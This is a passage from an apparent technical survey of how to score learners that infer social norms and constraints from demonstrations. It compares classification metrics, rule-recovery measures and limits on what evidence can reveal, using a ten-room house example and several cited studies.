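The opposite baseline, a norm that forbids everything, would also have been useful. Its accuracy would be only 0.42, but its average F1 over the three actions would be about 0.55, slightly higher than that of the rules learned from a quarter of the permissions. Those rules are clearly more accurate than a blanket ban, but F1 alone doesn't show this. The 0.995 was obtained with every permission given, so none of the 20 blocks was new to the learner. It shows how well the rules summarise known permissions, but is little evidence of how well they handle unfamiliar blocks. A tester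 who wants to measure generalisation should hold some pairs back.

Tan and colleagues also had the system collect or throw away all the blocks it was allowed to, with a correction after each mistake. It made about 6.3 mistakes on each task. A system that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 mistakes when collecting and 15 when throwing away, so the same number of mistakes is a much bigger improvement for throwing away.

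### Which pairs to test

The ten-room scores use uniform sampling, which gives every room the same weight, even those that nobody visits, such as room 3. The equivalent in a continuous space is to compare areas or volumes. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) uses "intersection over union", the size of the region that both the true and the learned norm forbid, divided by the size of the region that at least one of them forbids. For counts, this is TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is 0.40 for the rule learner and 0.33 for the constraint learner. It always ranks learners in the same order as F1 does on the same pairs.

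A tester could instead sample pairs in proportion to how often the demonstrators visit them. But demonstrators who obey the norm never enter an occupied bedroom, so this sample contains no forbidden pairs. Recall is then undefined, and a norm that allows everything is 100% accurate. Adding the actions that the demonstrators could have taken but didn't helps somewhat, but the sample may still omit room 3 because they had no reason to go near it. Without room 3, the rule learner's recall rises to 1.00 and the constraint learner's to 0.50, and both have an F1 of 0.67.

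This choice matters a lot for learners that treat anything unobserved as forbidden. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025), an agent extracts norms from demonstrations before it learns its task. If the demonstrators always took the same action in a state, the agent treats that action as obligatory, and if they took different actions, it treats them all as permitted. It treats every other action as forbidden unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

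In a simulated supermarket, the agent watched 1,000 trips to the shopping baskets and found an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 relevant positions. It then learned the task much faster than an ordinary learner, and without violations. Scheutz and Little do not report precision or recall, but both can be predicted from the method. If the demonstrators comply and the outcomes of actions are certain, recall is 1.00 because the agent permits only what it has seen. Precision is probably low. Counting only the four directions of movement, the agent forbids at least three moves in each of the 278 positions, or at least 834 in total, and a step onto free floor will rarely break the simulator's norms about collisions, shoplifting or unattended carts. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the best one. The agent would score 100% on pairs drawn from the demonstrations,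 because they would not include any wrongly forbidden moves.

Sampling pairs as each learner's own policy visits them tests the learners on different pairs. On the four trips, the rule learner enters only rooms 7 and 8 and classifies both correctly, so its accuracy is 1.00 despite its two unnecessary detours. The reward learner enters rooms 1 and 2, which are both forbidden, but it assigns a penalty to each, so its accuracy is also 1.00 if any penalty counts as "forbidden".

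Learners can also behave well with an inaccurate forbidden set. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared maps of the true and learned constraints in four grid settings. Three of the four methods produced policies close to the expert's, but in most settings the learned forbidden set was larger than the true one. A learner can also judge actions well and still break norms when it acts. In *NormGym*, the researchers trained a small model only to judge whether another agent's proposed move broke the norm. The model got better at judging, but when it had to act under new norms, it still never completed its task without a violation. Training on judging and acting together raised the success rate to 13.7%.

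*NormGym* also builds every test episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A tester can similarly sample the pairs that a planner would choose if it weren't given the norm. On the four trips, these are rooms 1, 2, 5 and 8. The rule learner's F1 on them is 0.80 and the constraint learner's is 0.67. This sample concentrates on tempting violations, so it works best alongside a uniform one. The tester should score every learner on the same pairs, whichever sample is used.

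Precision also depends on the ratio of permitted to forbidden pairs. If each permitted room appears twice as often, the rule learner's precision drops from 0.50 to 0.33, while its recall and balanced accuracy stay the same.

### Where to cut a graded output

The reward learner's F1 falls from 1.00 to 0.80 when the cut moves from 0 to 1, because room 2's penalty is only 0.5. With a cut at 1.75, only room 3 would count as forbidden and the F1 would be 0.50, the same as the constraint learner's.

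Rule learners can need a threshold too. If Tan and colleagues' robot is 75% sure that someone owns a wallet, its rule against throwing away owned objects has a value of 0.75 for that wallet. The robot doesn't throw the wallet away if this value is above a threshold set by the user. In Scobee and Sastry's constraint learner, the threshold determines when to stop adding constraints. With a lower threshold, the learner adds constraints that do less to explain the demonstrations, and more of those are wrong. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned model could fit the demonstrations very closely and still contain many false constraints.

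The obvious threshold of 0.5 can be badly wrong. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) trains a network to tell demonstrated states from states that a reward-seeking policy visits. The network outputs the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. This is lower than the probability that the state is permitted, because the policy visits permitted states too. If demonstrations make up the same share f of the data at every permitted state, the output is f times the probability that the state is permitted, so the correct threshold is 0.5f. With f = 0.4, a state that is certainly permitted has an output of 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 would forbid every state. Peng and Billard treat f as a parameter to tune.

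Trying many thresholds and reporting the best F1 gives learners that output graded scores an advantage over learners that output only yes or no. Choosing the threshold on a separate set of pairs and then keeping it fixed is fairer.

Another option is a score that needs no cut, most commonly the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots recall against the standard false positive rate for every possible cut. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden pair has a higher penalty than a randomly chosen permitted one, counting ties as half. The reward learner's AUC is 1.00. If it also subtracted 0.8 for the permitted room 9, perhaps because the demonstrators disliked the stairs, room 9 would have a higher penalty than room 2. One of the 21 forbidden-permitted comparisons would then be wrong, and the AUC would be 0.95. For a yes-or-no output, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so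 the rule learner gets 0.69 and the constraint learner 0.67.

AUC can be misleadingly high when forbidden actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pairs are forbidden, and a learner gives all 10 a higher penalty than 99% of the permitted pairs but a lower one than the remaining 1%. Its AUC is 0.99, but a threshold low enough to flag all 10 also flags about 100 permitted pairs, so precision is about 0.09. AUC also depends only on the order of the penalties, so dividing them all by 1,000 leaves it unchanged, although the penalties would then be too small to affect any route.

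### Learners that output probabilities

If a learner gives a probability p that an action is forbidden, a tester can score the probability itself. Let y be 1 if the action is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over the tested actions. The log score is the average of a term that equals −ln(p) if the action is forbidden and −ln(1 − p) if it is permitted. Lower is better for both, and a learner gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns.

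For an occupied bedroom, a p of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01 and a log score of 0.11, while a p of 0.6 has scores of 0.16 and 0.51. A p of 0 has a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score. The log score is therefore unsuitable for yes-or-no learners, since one mistake makes their average infinite. Their Brier score equals their error rate, which is 0.30 for the rule learner and 0.20 for the constraint learner. A baseline worth reporting is the Brier score from giving every room a probability of 0.3, the true share of forbidden rooms, which is 0.21.

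Some learners' outputs must first be converted into the probability that an action is forbidden. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents assign probabilities to norms, not actions. If two independent candidate norms both forbid entering room 4 and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the probability that at least one applies, making entry forbidden, is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A reward learner's penalty of 1.5 isn't a probability, so a tester would have to use separate data to fit a function that converts penalties into probabilities.

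A learner can also be scored against human judgements instead of a true norm. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, compared models of norm inference with the judgements of 200 people about two stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table and an onlooker may ask for its return. In the other, someone drops paper in the street. Tan and Ong used some participants' answers to calibrate the models, for instance on how likely people are to act given a norm and a desire. Other participants saw what people did and judged how likely the norm and the desires were. Tan and Ong then correlated these judgements with the models' predictions.

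| Model | Returning trays (obligation) | Not littering (prohibition) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm affects actions directly and through desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norm affects actions directly; desires are independent of it | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norm affects actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The correlations are high, but they are a poor way to choose between the models. For the tray story, the model in which norms work only through desires scores best. Participants' other answers contradict that model, because participants expected the norm to change what people do even when the desire stayed the same. A model with no norm does as well as the full one. Correlation also misses constant errors, because predictions that were all 0.2 too high would still correlate perfectly. The average squared difference between the model's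 probabilities and people's would detect such errors.

### Obligations

Someone breaks an obligation by failing to act, so there is often no single action to mark as the violation. Suppose the river in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulated world passes the pollution limit five times in a run of 1,000 steps, and each time the cleaner fails to clean it within the 20 steps allowed. If the tester scores each step and marks a violation at each missed deadline, a learner that has not learned the obligation is right on 995 steps, or 99.5%. If the tester instead scores each period from when the river passes the limit to the deadline, the same learner misses all five violations.

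The sample should include stretches in which the agent acts in time, acts late or never acts. A learner that has inferred a deadline of 30 steps instead of 20 misclassifies a stretch only when the cleaning happens between steps 21 and 30. If the demonstrators always clean within five steps, testing on their records will not reveal the error. The learner may also have inferred the wrong trigger, so the tester should include stretches that begin when either the true norm or the learned norm is triggered.

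Dell'Anna and colleagues classify whole runs. Their norms are prohibitions that apply for a stretch of road, such as a ban on driving faster than 70 km/h between the 2nd and 7th kilometres. A run breaks the norm if it contains at least one violation. They label runs by the system's objectives, here low emissions and a short travel time, instead of by a true norm. They use accuracy because the runs divide fairly evenly, with 52.5% acceptable. Their initial, randomly chosen speed limits averaged 54% accuracy, barely better than calling every run compliant. When the program could revise the limits freely and kept the most accurate revision, the average rose to 78%.

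If an obligation has no deadline, the natural unit to classify is again the whole run. From two complete shopping trips, Scheutz and Little's program inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay and be at the exit. The simulator's norm against shoplifting only forbids leaving with unpaid food. A shopper who finds nothing to buy and leaves breaks the learned obligation to pay but not the true norm, and a test made up of successful shopping trips would not include this case.

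## Scoring the recovery of the rules themselves

Classifier scores are calculated from verdicts on actions, without checking the rule behind them. When a learner outputs explicit rules, a tester can also check whether the learner found the true norm. The tester can count a rule as a match if it has the same wording as the true norm, is logically equivalent to it, or gives the same verdict in every case that can occur in the test world.

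A program can compare the wording of two rules by putting both into a standard layout and checking them symbol by symbol. This is quick, but it counts rules as different even when they mean the same thing. For example, "always not in an occupied bedroom" and "not eventually in an occupied bedroom" would not match, although no run can satisfy one and break the other.

Two formulas are logically equivalent if they agree on every run in every possible world. To check this, a program builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs on which they disagree. If it accepts no runs, the formulas are equivalent. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas, but most learned norms are short.

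Rules that aren't equivalent can still give the same result for everything that can happen in a particular world. For example, the standard and weaker versions of "return the key before leaving the building" give different results only if a robot stays inside with the key forever. If the robot leaves the building in every test run, the tests can't distinguish the two versions.

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives another example, in which a traveller can get from a to d only through b or c. A ban on going to b after a then has the same effect as an obligation to go to c after a. To check for this kind of agreement, a tester adds the memory needed to track both norms to the state, then searches for a possible run that breaks one norm but not the other. The norms may stop agreeing if someone builds a third road from a to d, so a tester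 who cares about new environments should require logical equivalence.

### Partial credit

Two common ways to give partial credit are edit distance and set overlap. Edit distance is the minimum number of symbols to insert, delete or replace to turn one formula into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer formula and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Set overlap is the intersection over union of the two forbidden sets.

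In the ten-room house, the true norm has three symbols: "always", "not" and "in an occupied bedroom".

| Learned formula | Exact wording | Edit similarity | Set overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| always not in a red-door room | 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| always in an occupied bedroom | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| not eventually in an occupied bedroom | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The only correct formula has the lowest edit similarity. The rule about red doors scores 0.67, the same as a rule that requires the robot to spend all its time in occupied bedrooms. The scores also depend on the vocabulary. If "occupied" and "bedroom" are separate symbols joined by "and", the similarity of the red-door rule falls to 0.40.

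Set overlap is the better measure of meaning. The red-door rule scores 2/5, and the constraint learner's ban on room 1 scores 1/3. For norms that require memory, the forbidden set contains whole runs, possibly infinitely many, so the tester has to estimate the overlap from a sample.

### A study with 68 candidate norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan scored their learner by counting the norms it learned, treating a norm as learned once its probability reached 0.95. Three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian") acted in the world of orchards and rivers, and followed up to five norms with complete certainty. A fourth agent, the learner, watched them for 300 steps. It started with 68 candidate norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, and gave each an initial probability of 0.05. The results are averages over 13 runs per condition.

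The learner used Bayes' rule to update each norm's probability according to how much better the norm predicted the other agents' actions. Raising a probability from 0.05 to 0.95 changes the odds from 1 to 19 to 19 to 1, so the observed actions must be 361 times as likely with the norm as without it.

Precision here is the share of learned norms that the experienced agents followed, and recall is the share of followed norms that the learner found. The last column is a rough estimate from these averages. For example, with five active norms, a recall of 0.83 means the learner found about 4.2 of them, and a precision of 0.32 then implies that it learned about 13 norms in total.

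| Active norms | Precision / recall after 75 steps | Precision / recall after 300 steps | False norms after 300 steps (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.57 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.12 / 0.82 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.24 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.83 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.35 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.83 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.32 / 0.83 | 9 |

With more time, the learner found more of the true norms but also accepted more false ones. With five active norms, F1 rose from 0.33 after 75 steps to 0.49 after 150, then fell to 0.46 by the end.

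The learner accepted about nine false norms whether one norm was active or five. Its final precision was much lower with one active norm (0.06) than with five (0.32) because there were fewer true norms to find. A learner that accepted all 68 candidates would have a precision of about 0.015 with one active norm and 0.07 with five, so the actual learner did roughly four times as well as this baseline in both conditions. When no norms were active, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report 0.00 for both precision and recall, but recall is undefined in that case. The number of false norms would be more useful.

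The learner most often missed the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples, which had an average probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the learner tended to infer that no such obligation existed.

A tester can also drop the threshold and report the average belief in the true norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did this in an experiment where six agents died in turn and novices replaced them. A lifespan of 50 steps was enough to pass on the prohibition against eating too many apples, but even 600 steps did not reliably preserve the obligations. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a novice had few agents to learn from. Every 10 steps, agents also redrew the norms they would follow, which could make them abandon an obligation halfway through. Average belief works like recall without precision, since an agent that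 believed every candidate norm would get a perfect score.

### Why so many learned norms were false

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan inspected the runs and found two causes. First, the learner mistook regularities in the world for norms. For instance, it learned "do not move when the river is more than 55% polluted". The experienced agents had no such rule, but the cleaner kept pollution below that level, so they didn't face that situation.

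Whether this counts as an error depends on the scoring standard. The learned ban is not equivalent to any true norm, but it gives no wrong verdicts while the cleaner does its job. If the cleaner left, an agent that followed the ban would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

The second cause was logical overlap. The list contains the cleaner's obligation at seven pollution thresholds, from 30% to 60% in steps of 5 percentage points. If the true norm is to clean above 30%, the obligations to clean above 35%, 40% and so on follow from it. A learner that infers all seven is right about when the cleaner must clean, but its precision is 1/7, or 0.14.

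The learner believed the weaker versions because it updated each candidate as though it were the only norm in force. When the cleaner started work at 45% pollution, the learner could give full credit to each of the rules for 30%, 35% and 40%. A learner that considered sets of norms together could have inferred that the 30% rule already explained the cleaning and given the others little support, which is called explaining away. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan avoided considering sets because 68 candidates have 2⁶⁸ possible subsets.

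Grouping related rules could change the score considerably. Suppose a learner believes 13 norms: four of the five true ones, five weaker versions of those four, and four that are simply wrong. (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan don't report the actual split.)

- Counting every rule separately gives a precision of 4/13, or 0.31.
- Removing the five redundant rules gives 4/8, or 0.50.
- Counting the redundant rules as correct gives 9/13, or 0.69.

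Counting redundant rules as correct rewards padding, because a learner can raise its precision by listing weaker versions of a rule it is already sure of. Removing them is safer. A workable procedure has three steps:

1. Delete every learned rule that follows from the other learned rules.
2. For precision, take the share of the remaining rules that follow from the true norms.
3. For recall, take the share of true norms that follow from the learned rules taken together.

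Under this procedure, a rule that is too weak lowers recall and a rule that is too strong lowers precision. A learner that outputs only "clean above 35%" makes no false claim but misses the true norm. If the true norm protects apples on other agents' land and the learner outputs "never step on other agents' land", its rule covers the true norm but also forbids actions that the norm allows.

In step 3, the tester needs to take the learned rules together. In the ten-room house, a learner might output "do not enter room 1", "do not enter room 2" and "do not enter room 3". No single rule covers the true norm, but the three together do, given which bedrooms are occupied. The tester should say whether such facts about the world count as premises.

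Without grouping, precision also depends on how finely the tester divides the candidates. Adding thresholds of 31%, 32% and 33% would give the learner more redundant rules to infer, lowering its precision even though it had learned just as much about the river.

### Scoring the behaviour that the rules allow

Cranefield and colleagues faced the same overlap and stopped counting rules. Their program considers simple temporal rules about a traveller on a graph, such as "never visit n" or "after c, go next to n". For each rule it keeps the odds that the rule is in force, compared with the hypothesis that there are no norms. Each observation D changes the odds:

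new odds = old odds × P(D | norm) / P(D | no norms)

Suppose a traveller can go from a to d through either b or c, the two routes are equally attractive, and travellers choose to comply with norms 99% of the time. If the traveller goes through c, the probability of that route under a ban on b is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. Without norms it is 0.5, so the odds of the ban almost double. The odds of an obligation to go through c rise by the same factor. The two rules stay tied as long as these are the only routes, but a tester who scored the rules by their wording would call one correct and the other false.

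Sanctions also count as evidence. In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues assume that bystanders notice 99% of violations and sanction 99% of those they notice, and that 1% of steps are punished for unrelated reasons. A sanction right after a step that the norm forbids therefore multiplies the norm's odds by about 98.

Cranefield and colleagues scored the program by having an agent follow the highest-ranked rules and examining its plans. Precision was the share of the agent's plans that complied with the true norms, and recall was the share of all compliant plans that the agent used. Compliance is the positive class, so rules that are too restrictive lower recall.

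On a 35-node graph, precision was 65% and recall was 96% after 20 observations with a 1% violation rate. The program nearly always selected 18 rules, but the scenario had seven true norms. If only exact matches had counted, precision could not have exceeded 7/18, or 39%, even if the program had selected every true norm.

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015), an earlier abstract of the same work, reported an F1 as high as 0.95 in a graph with almost 2,000 possible norms. That figure also describes plans, so it does not mean that the program identified 95% of the norms.

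Cranefield and colleagues compared their Bayesian program with Oren and Meneguzzi's, which inferred about 27 norms and scored zero on both measures from the fifth observation onwards. Its norms were so restrictive that it rejected the compliant plans. The true norms were all written in the Bayesian program's language, which could have favoured that program. Cranefield and colleagues argue the comparison is still valid because they scored behaviour. This removes the advantage of matching the wording, but a program that can't express a norm may still choose the wrong plans.

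### Norms stated in ordinary language

Language models can state a norm in a sentence, but no program can reliably test whether two English sentences mean the same thing, so *NormGym* uses another language model as a judge. Seven language-model agents wrote their current belief about the hidden norm at every one of 200 steps, for each of 50 norms, giving 70,000 beliefs in total. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored each belief from 1 to 7 against the true norm. A 7 means the same rule in any wording, a 5 means the right behaviour and feature but the wrong specific rule, and a 1 means an unrelated rule.

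To check the judge, the researchers asked 30 people to look at ten beliefs each, 300 in total. The raters saw the true norm, the stated belief, and the judge's score with its reasons, then rated their agreement with the judge from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4. Raters agreed or strongly agreed in 70% of cases and disagreed in 14%.

This is fairly weak support, because people who see a score and a plausible argument for it are likely to agree with it. A better test would have raters score the beliefs without seeing the judge's answer. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the seven agents, so it scored its own beliefs as well as the other agents'.

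The scale is also lenient towards extra rules. A belief that contains the correct rule plus an incorrect constraint can get a 6. In a separate analysis, the researchers had the judge split each agent's final belief into rules. For Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, 43% of the rules were spurious, meaning they were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. Another 29% repeated the task instructions. In one case the model correctly described how to queue but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. Testers should report both the score for the whole belief and the share of spurious rules, since Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner also tended to believe too many rules.

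In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a debate between language models. A newcomer discusses exam questions with two established members, who reply "No response." unless its message follows a hidden norm. The 48 norms include adding a check mark and replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". A program can check each norm, so the main score is the share of the newcomer's messages that comply.

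In some trials, the established members also had personal habits that nobody enforced. In one example, the norm was to include a particular symbol, and the members' habits were to use another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's written description of the norm required all four. Scored rule by rule, that description has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/4. Extra rules like these can hurt performance. When Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, the strongest model's compliance and accuracy both fell by more than half.

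A tester could convert a stated belief into verdicts on moves instead of scoring the sentence directly. *NormGym* defines every norm by a formal condition, so the tester could ask a model whether the belief permits each of several hundred moves, then compare the model's answers with that condition. The result would still depend on how well the model interprets the belief, but people could check individual verdicts more easily than a score from 1 to 7.

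### Comparing learners that state no rule

The reward learner in the ten-room house has no sentence to score. Giving it a zero would let any rule learner with a partly correct sentence win by default, and leaving it out would remove the comparison. *NormGym* includes such a learner, a network that estimates the value of each action from rewards and penalties, and rightly lists its belief accuracy as undefined.

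A learner's failure to state a rule is also poor evidence that it handles norms badly. Wynn and colleagues tested several add-on modules that edit the newcomer's messages. The most successful one rewrites them to resemble the other members' messages without stating any rule, and 61% of its messages complied. Another module writes down a rule and then applies it. With the largest model, 63% of its messages complied, but only 12% and 6% did with two smaller ones. The reward learner in the ten-room house states no rule either, yet its forbidden set can match the true one exactly.

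A tester could fit a sentence to the reward table, but the score would partly measure the fitting method. To compare families of learners, it is better to score forbidden sets or behaviour, and to report rule recovery separately for the learners that output rules.

Rule recovery remains useful because people can read rules. Someone who sees "do not enter rooms with red doors" can spot the mistake before the robot makes a trip. In *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated beliefs included, for 56 steps, a rule that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups, although its observations included 173 unsanctioned moves that broke this supposed rule. The researchers could identify this failure because the belief was in words.

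Rules are also easier to correct. Changing "with red doors" to "that are occupied bedrooms" fixes the rule learner's routes on trips 2 and 3. To fix the reward learner's routes, someone would have to work out that the subtraction must exceed 2 for room 1 and 1 for room 2, then recheck both numbers whenever the payoffs changed. The owner can also see from the rule that the robot took the long way round on trip 3 because room 5 has a red door.

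## Which norms the evidence could have revealed

Most of the scores so far penalize the rule learner and the constraint learner for not forbidding room 3. But the demonstrators had no reason to enter it anyway, so their recordings would look the same if the room were empty. A tester has to decide whether to penalize a learner for missing a norm that its evidence could not reveal.

### Non-binding norms

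A norm is non-binding in a task if removing it leaves the demonstrators' best behaviour unchanged. More exactly, let N be the set of true norms, and let Opt(N) be the set of policies that earn the most reward in the task among those that comply with N. A norm n is non-binding if

Opt(N without n) = Opt(N).

It is non-binding in a set of demonstrations if this holds for every task in the set.

Suppose compliant people make the four trips. Without the ban on room 1, their best route on trip 1 would change from room 7 (worth 8) to room 1 (worth 10), so that ban binds. The ban on room 2 binds on trip 2 in the same way. The ban on room 3 doesn't bind on any trip. But "Do not enter occupied bedrooms" binds as a whole, so a tester who scores whole rules would leave nothing out. The definition should therefore apply to the units being scored, which are rules for rule recovery and state-action pairs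 for classification.

When norms overlap, a tester should remove them as a group as well as one at a time. Suppose a second house rule bans rooms where someone is asleep, and the person in room 1 is asleep. Removing either rule alone changes nothing, because the other still keeps people out. Both rules then look non-binding, although people would go through room 1 if both were removed.

Optimisation theory has a related test for continuous movement. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write a norm as a function c that must not exceed zero and give it a multiplier λ, which measures how strongly the norm constrains the solution. At a locally optimal solution, λc = 0, so if the demonstrator stays strictly inside the limit (c < 0), λ must be zero and the norm drops out of the equations that describe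 the demonstrator's behaviour.

However, this test is only local. Someone who walks through room 7 on trip 1 is nowhere near room 1, so the multiplier for room 1 is zero, even though they took that route because room 1 is banned. A tester who has a planner should remove the norm and plan again.

### Why the likelihood gives no reason to add them

Real demonstrators are not perfectly rational, so a norm can also bind to a degree. The likelihood that Scobee and Sastry use to choose constraints measures this degree. In their model, the probability of a run ξ with reward R(ξ) is

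P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible runs. A ban deletes some runs from that sum. If the deleted runs had a total probability of p, and none of them was demonstrated, the probability of every remaining run is divided by 1 − p. Each demonstration therefore adds −ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood.

On trip 1, the route through room 1 has a probability of about 0.88 without a ban, so banning it adds 2.11 per demonstration. Suppose that on trip 4 people could also cut through room 3, for a reward of only 1. That route has a probability of about 0.00012, and banning it adds about 0.00012 per demonstration.

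Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold applies to this gain. Their main results use a threshold of 0.1, so a ban must remove at least 9.5% of the probability in the current model. Recording more people doesn't help with room 3, because the threshold applies to the average gain, not the total.

The same thing happened in their simulated test, where agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. One true norm banned the diagonal move up and to the left, which agents heading right would hardly ever make. After 100 demonstrations, the program had not listed the ban.

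Lowering the threshold is a risky remedy. The gain −ln(1 − p) is never negative, so an extra ban never worsens the fit. Scobee and Sastry point out that a program free to choose any set of bans would forbid every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations.

Their experiment with 16 volunteers shows both problems. The volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, and the program correctly placed an obstacle in the middle. It left out some of the obstacle's cells because the bans it had already chosen made those cells unlikely to be visited. A lower threshold could have added them, but it could also have added more cells outside the obstacle, and the program had already marked three of those.

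### Behaviour that people avoid for convenience

People avoid many permitted actions because they are slow, tiring or pointless. A learner that ignores these reasons will mistake inconvenience for prohibition.

Oren and Meneguzzi's basic program can make this mistake because it lists as a potential prohibition anything that would have served the agents' goals but they always avoided.

On the four trips, compliant people go through rooms 7, 4, 5 and 8. They never choose the alternatives (room 1, room 2 and the detour), so the program lists all three as potential prohibitions. Both rooms are in fact prohibited, but the detour is allowed, and people avoid it because it is worth only 4.

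Oren and Meneguzzi's second version, which tolerates occasional violations, counts the evidence for and against every possible norm. An obligation needs at least one supporting case, but a prohibition with no counter-examples is kept even without support. If we ignore the contexts attached to each norm, this version would forbid rooms 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10 because nobody entered them. It would correctly forbid room 3, but for the same reason that it would wrongly forbid rooms 6, 9 and 10.

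Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that false positives can arise from differences in the cost of actions and from places that agents can reach only by breaking another norm. They consider the second kind harmless in practice, because compliant agents can't get to those places. That is reasonable while the norms stay the same, but the false prohibition matters if someone lifts the ban on the only way in.

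We can often use payoffs to distinguish norms from convenience. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses the principle that if an optimal demonstrator passes up a higher-reward run that satisfies all the known constraints, that run must break an unknown one. Avoiding room 1 passes this test because people gave up 2 units of reward to do it, but avoiding the detour fails because it gained them at least 4.

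The test is weaker if demonstrators are careless. If people are often content with 90% of the best available reward, choosing room 4 for a reward of 9 over room 2 for 10 is no evidence of a ban, but choosing 8 over 10 still is. In a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was below 90% of the cost of the path the human driver took. Between 90% and 100%, they assumed that the probability of the path being unsafe fell from 1 to 0.

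When payoffs are unknown, variety among the demonstrators can help distinguish norms from preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups recordings by the demonstrators' preferences while inferring the constraints they share. If people who like quiet routes and people who like fast ones all avoid a room, a norm is a more plausible explanation than preference. Variety in the tasks also helps, because a norm that doesn't affect behavior in one task may affect it in another. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* describes how to fit one constraint to several tasks with different known rewards.

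### Limits that more demonstrations cannot remove

Chou and colleagues also prove that some parts of a forbidden region are impossible to learn with certainty. If an agent can move at most a distance Δx in one step, its demonstrations can prove a state unsafe only if that state lies within Δx of the region's edge. In continuous time, they can prove only the boundary itself unsafe.

A run that starts and ends in safe places has to cross the outer part of the region to reach the middle. If the demonstrator avoids such a run even though it would have had a higher reward, at least one state along it must be forbidden, but a forbidden state at the edge is enough to explain this. Similarly, if people in the house can reach a cupboard only through room 1, their detours can show that room 1 is off limits, but not whether the cupboard is.

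The demonstrators' goals can further limit how much of a norm is learnable. Chou and colleagues describe a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, where people take the shortest permitted path. At the start, 2²⁵ forbidden sets are possible. Four demonstrations reduce these to 256 if the learner only marks visited cells as safe, and to 3 if it also uses the shorter paths that people passed up. The learner cannot tell the last three sets apart, which differ only in two cells, because no task offers a shorter path through just one of those cells.

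A score that compares whole regions includes these unlearnable parts. Zhang and colleagues' method makes small changes to the demonstrator's actions in a learned model of the world, keeps the variants that earn more reward, and treats them as violations. Across four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions it inferred had an average intersection over union of 0.707 with the true ones, compared with 0.425 for the better of two rival methods. The rivals had also received recordings that could contain violations.

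The accuracy of the map did not predict how well a planner using it followed the norm. With the most accurate map, which scored 0.815 on a maze with a disk-shaped obstacle, the planner broke the norm on 8% of time steps, while a planner with the true map never did. With the least accurate map, which scored 0.590, the gap between the two planners was only 2.4 percentage points. One possible reason is that errors deep inside an obstacle don't affect the route. This evidence is weak because results varied a lot between training runs.

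Lindner and colleagues prove an equally strict limit for norms that cap averages. Their method accepts the policies that are weighted averages of the demonstrators' behaviour, and these policies form a "convex hull". No policy outside the hull can be certified safe, because for any such policy there is some combination of rewards and constraints under which every demonstrator acted optimally but the policy is unsafe (Corollary 1).

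In the lift example, the robot that uses lift A for 10% of its trips is safe if the norm only limits lift A. But the recordings, which show lift A used for 20% and 45% of trips, fit equally well with a norm that limits lift B to 80% of trips, and this robot would break that norm. The result depends on the demonstrators' rewards being unknown, because the alternative explanation can then involve different rewards as well as a different norm.

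### What a binding norm hides about the reward

A binding norm leaves evidence in the demonstrators' behaviour, but it also hides part of their reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies a learner that knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. Identifiability is how far perfect knowledge of the behaviour would determine that reward.

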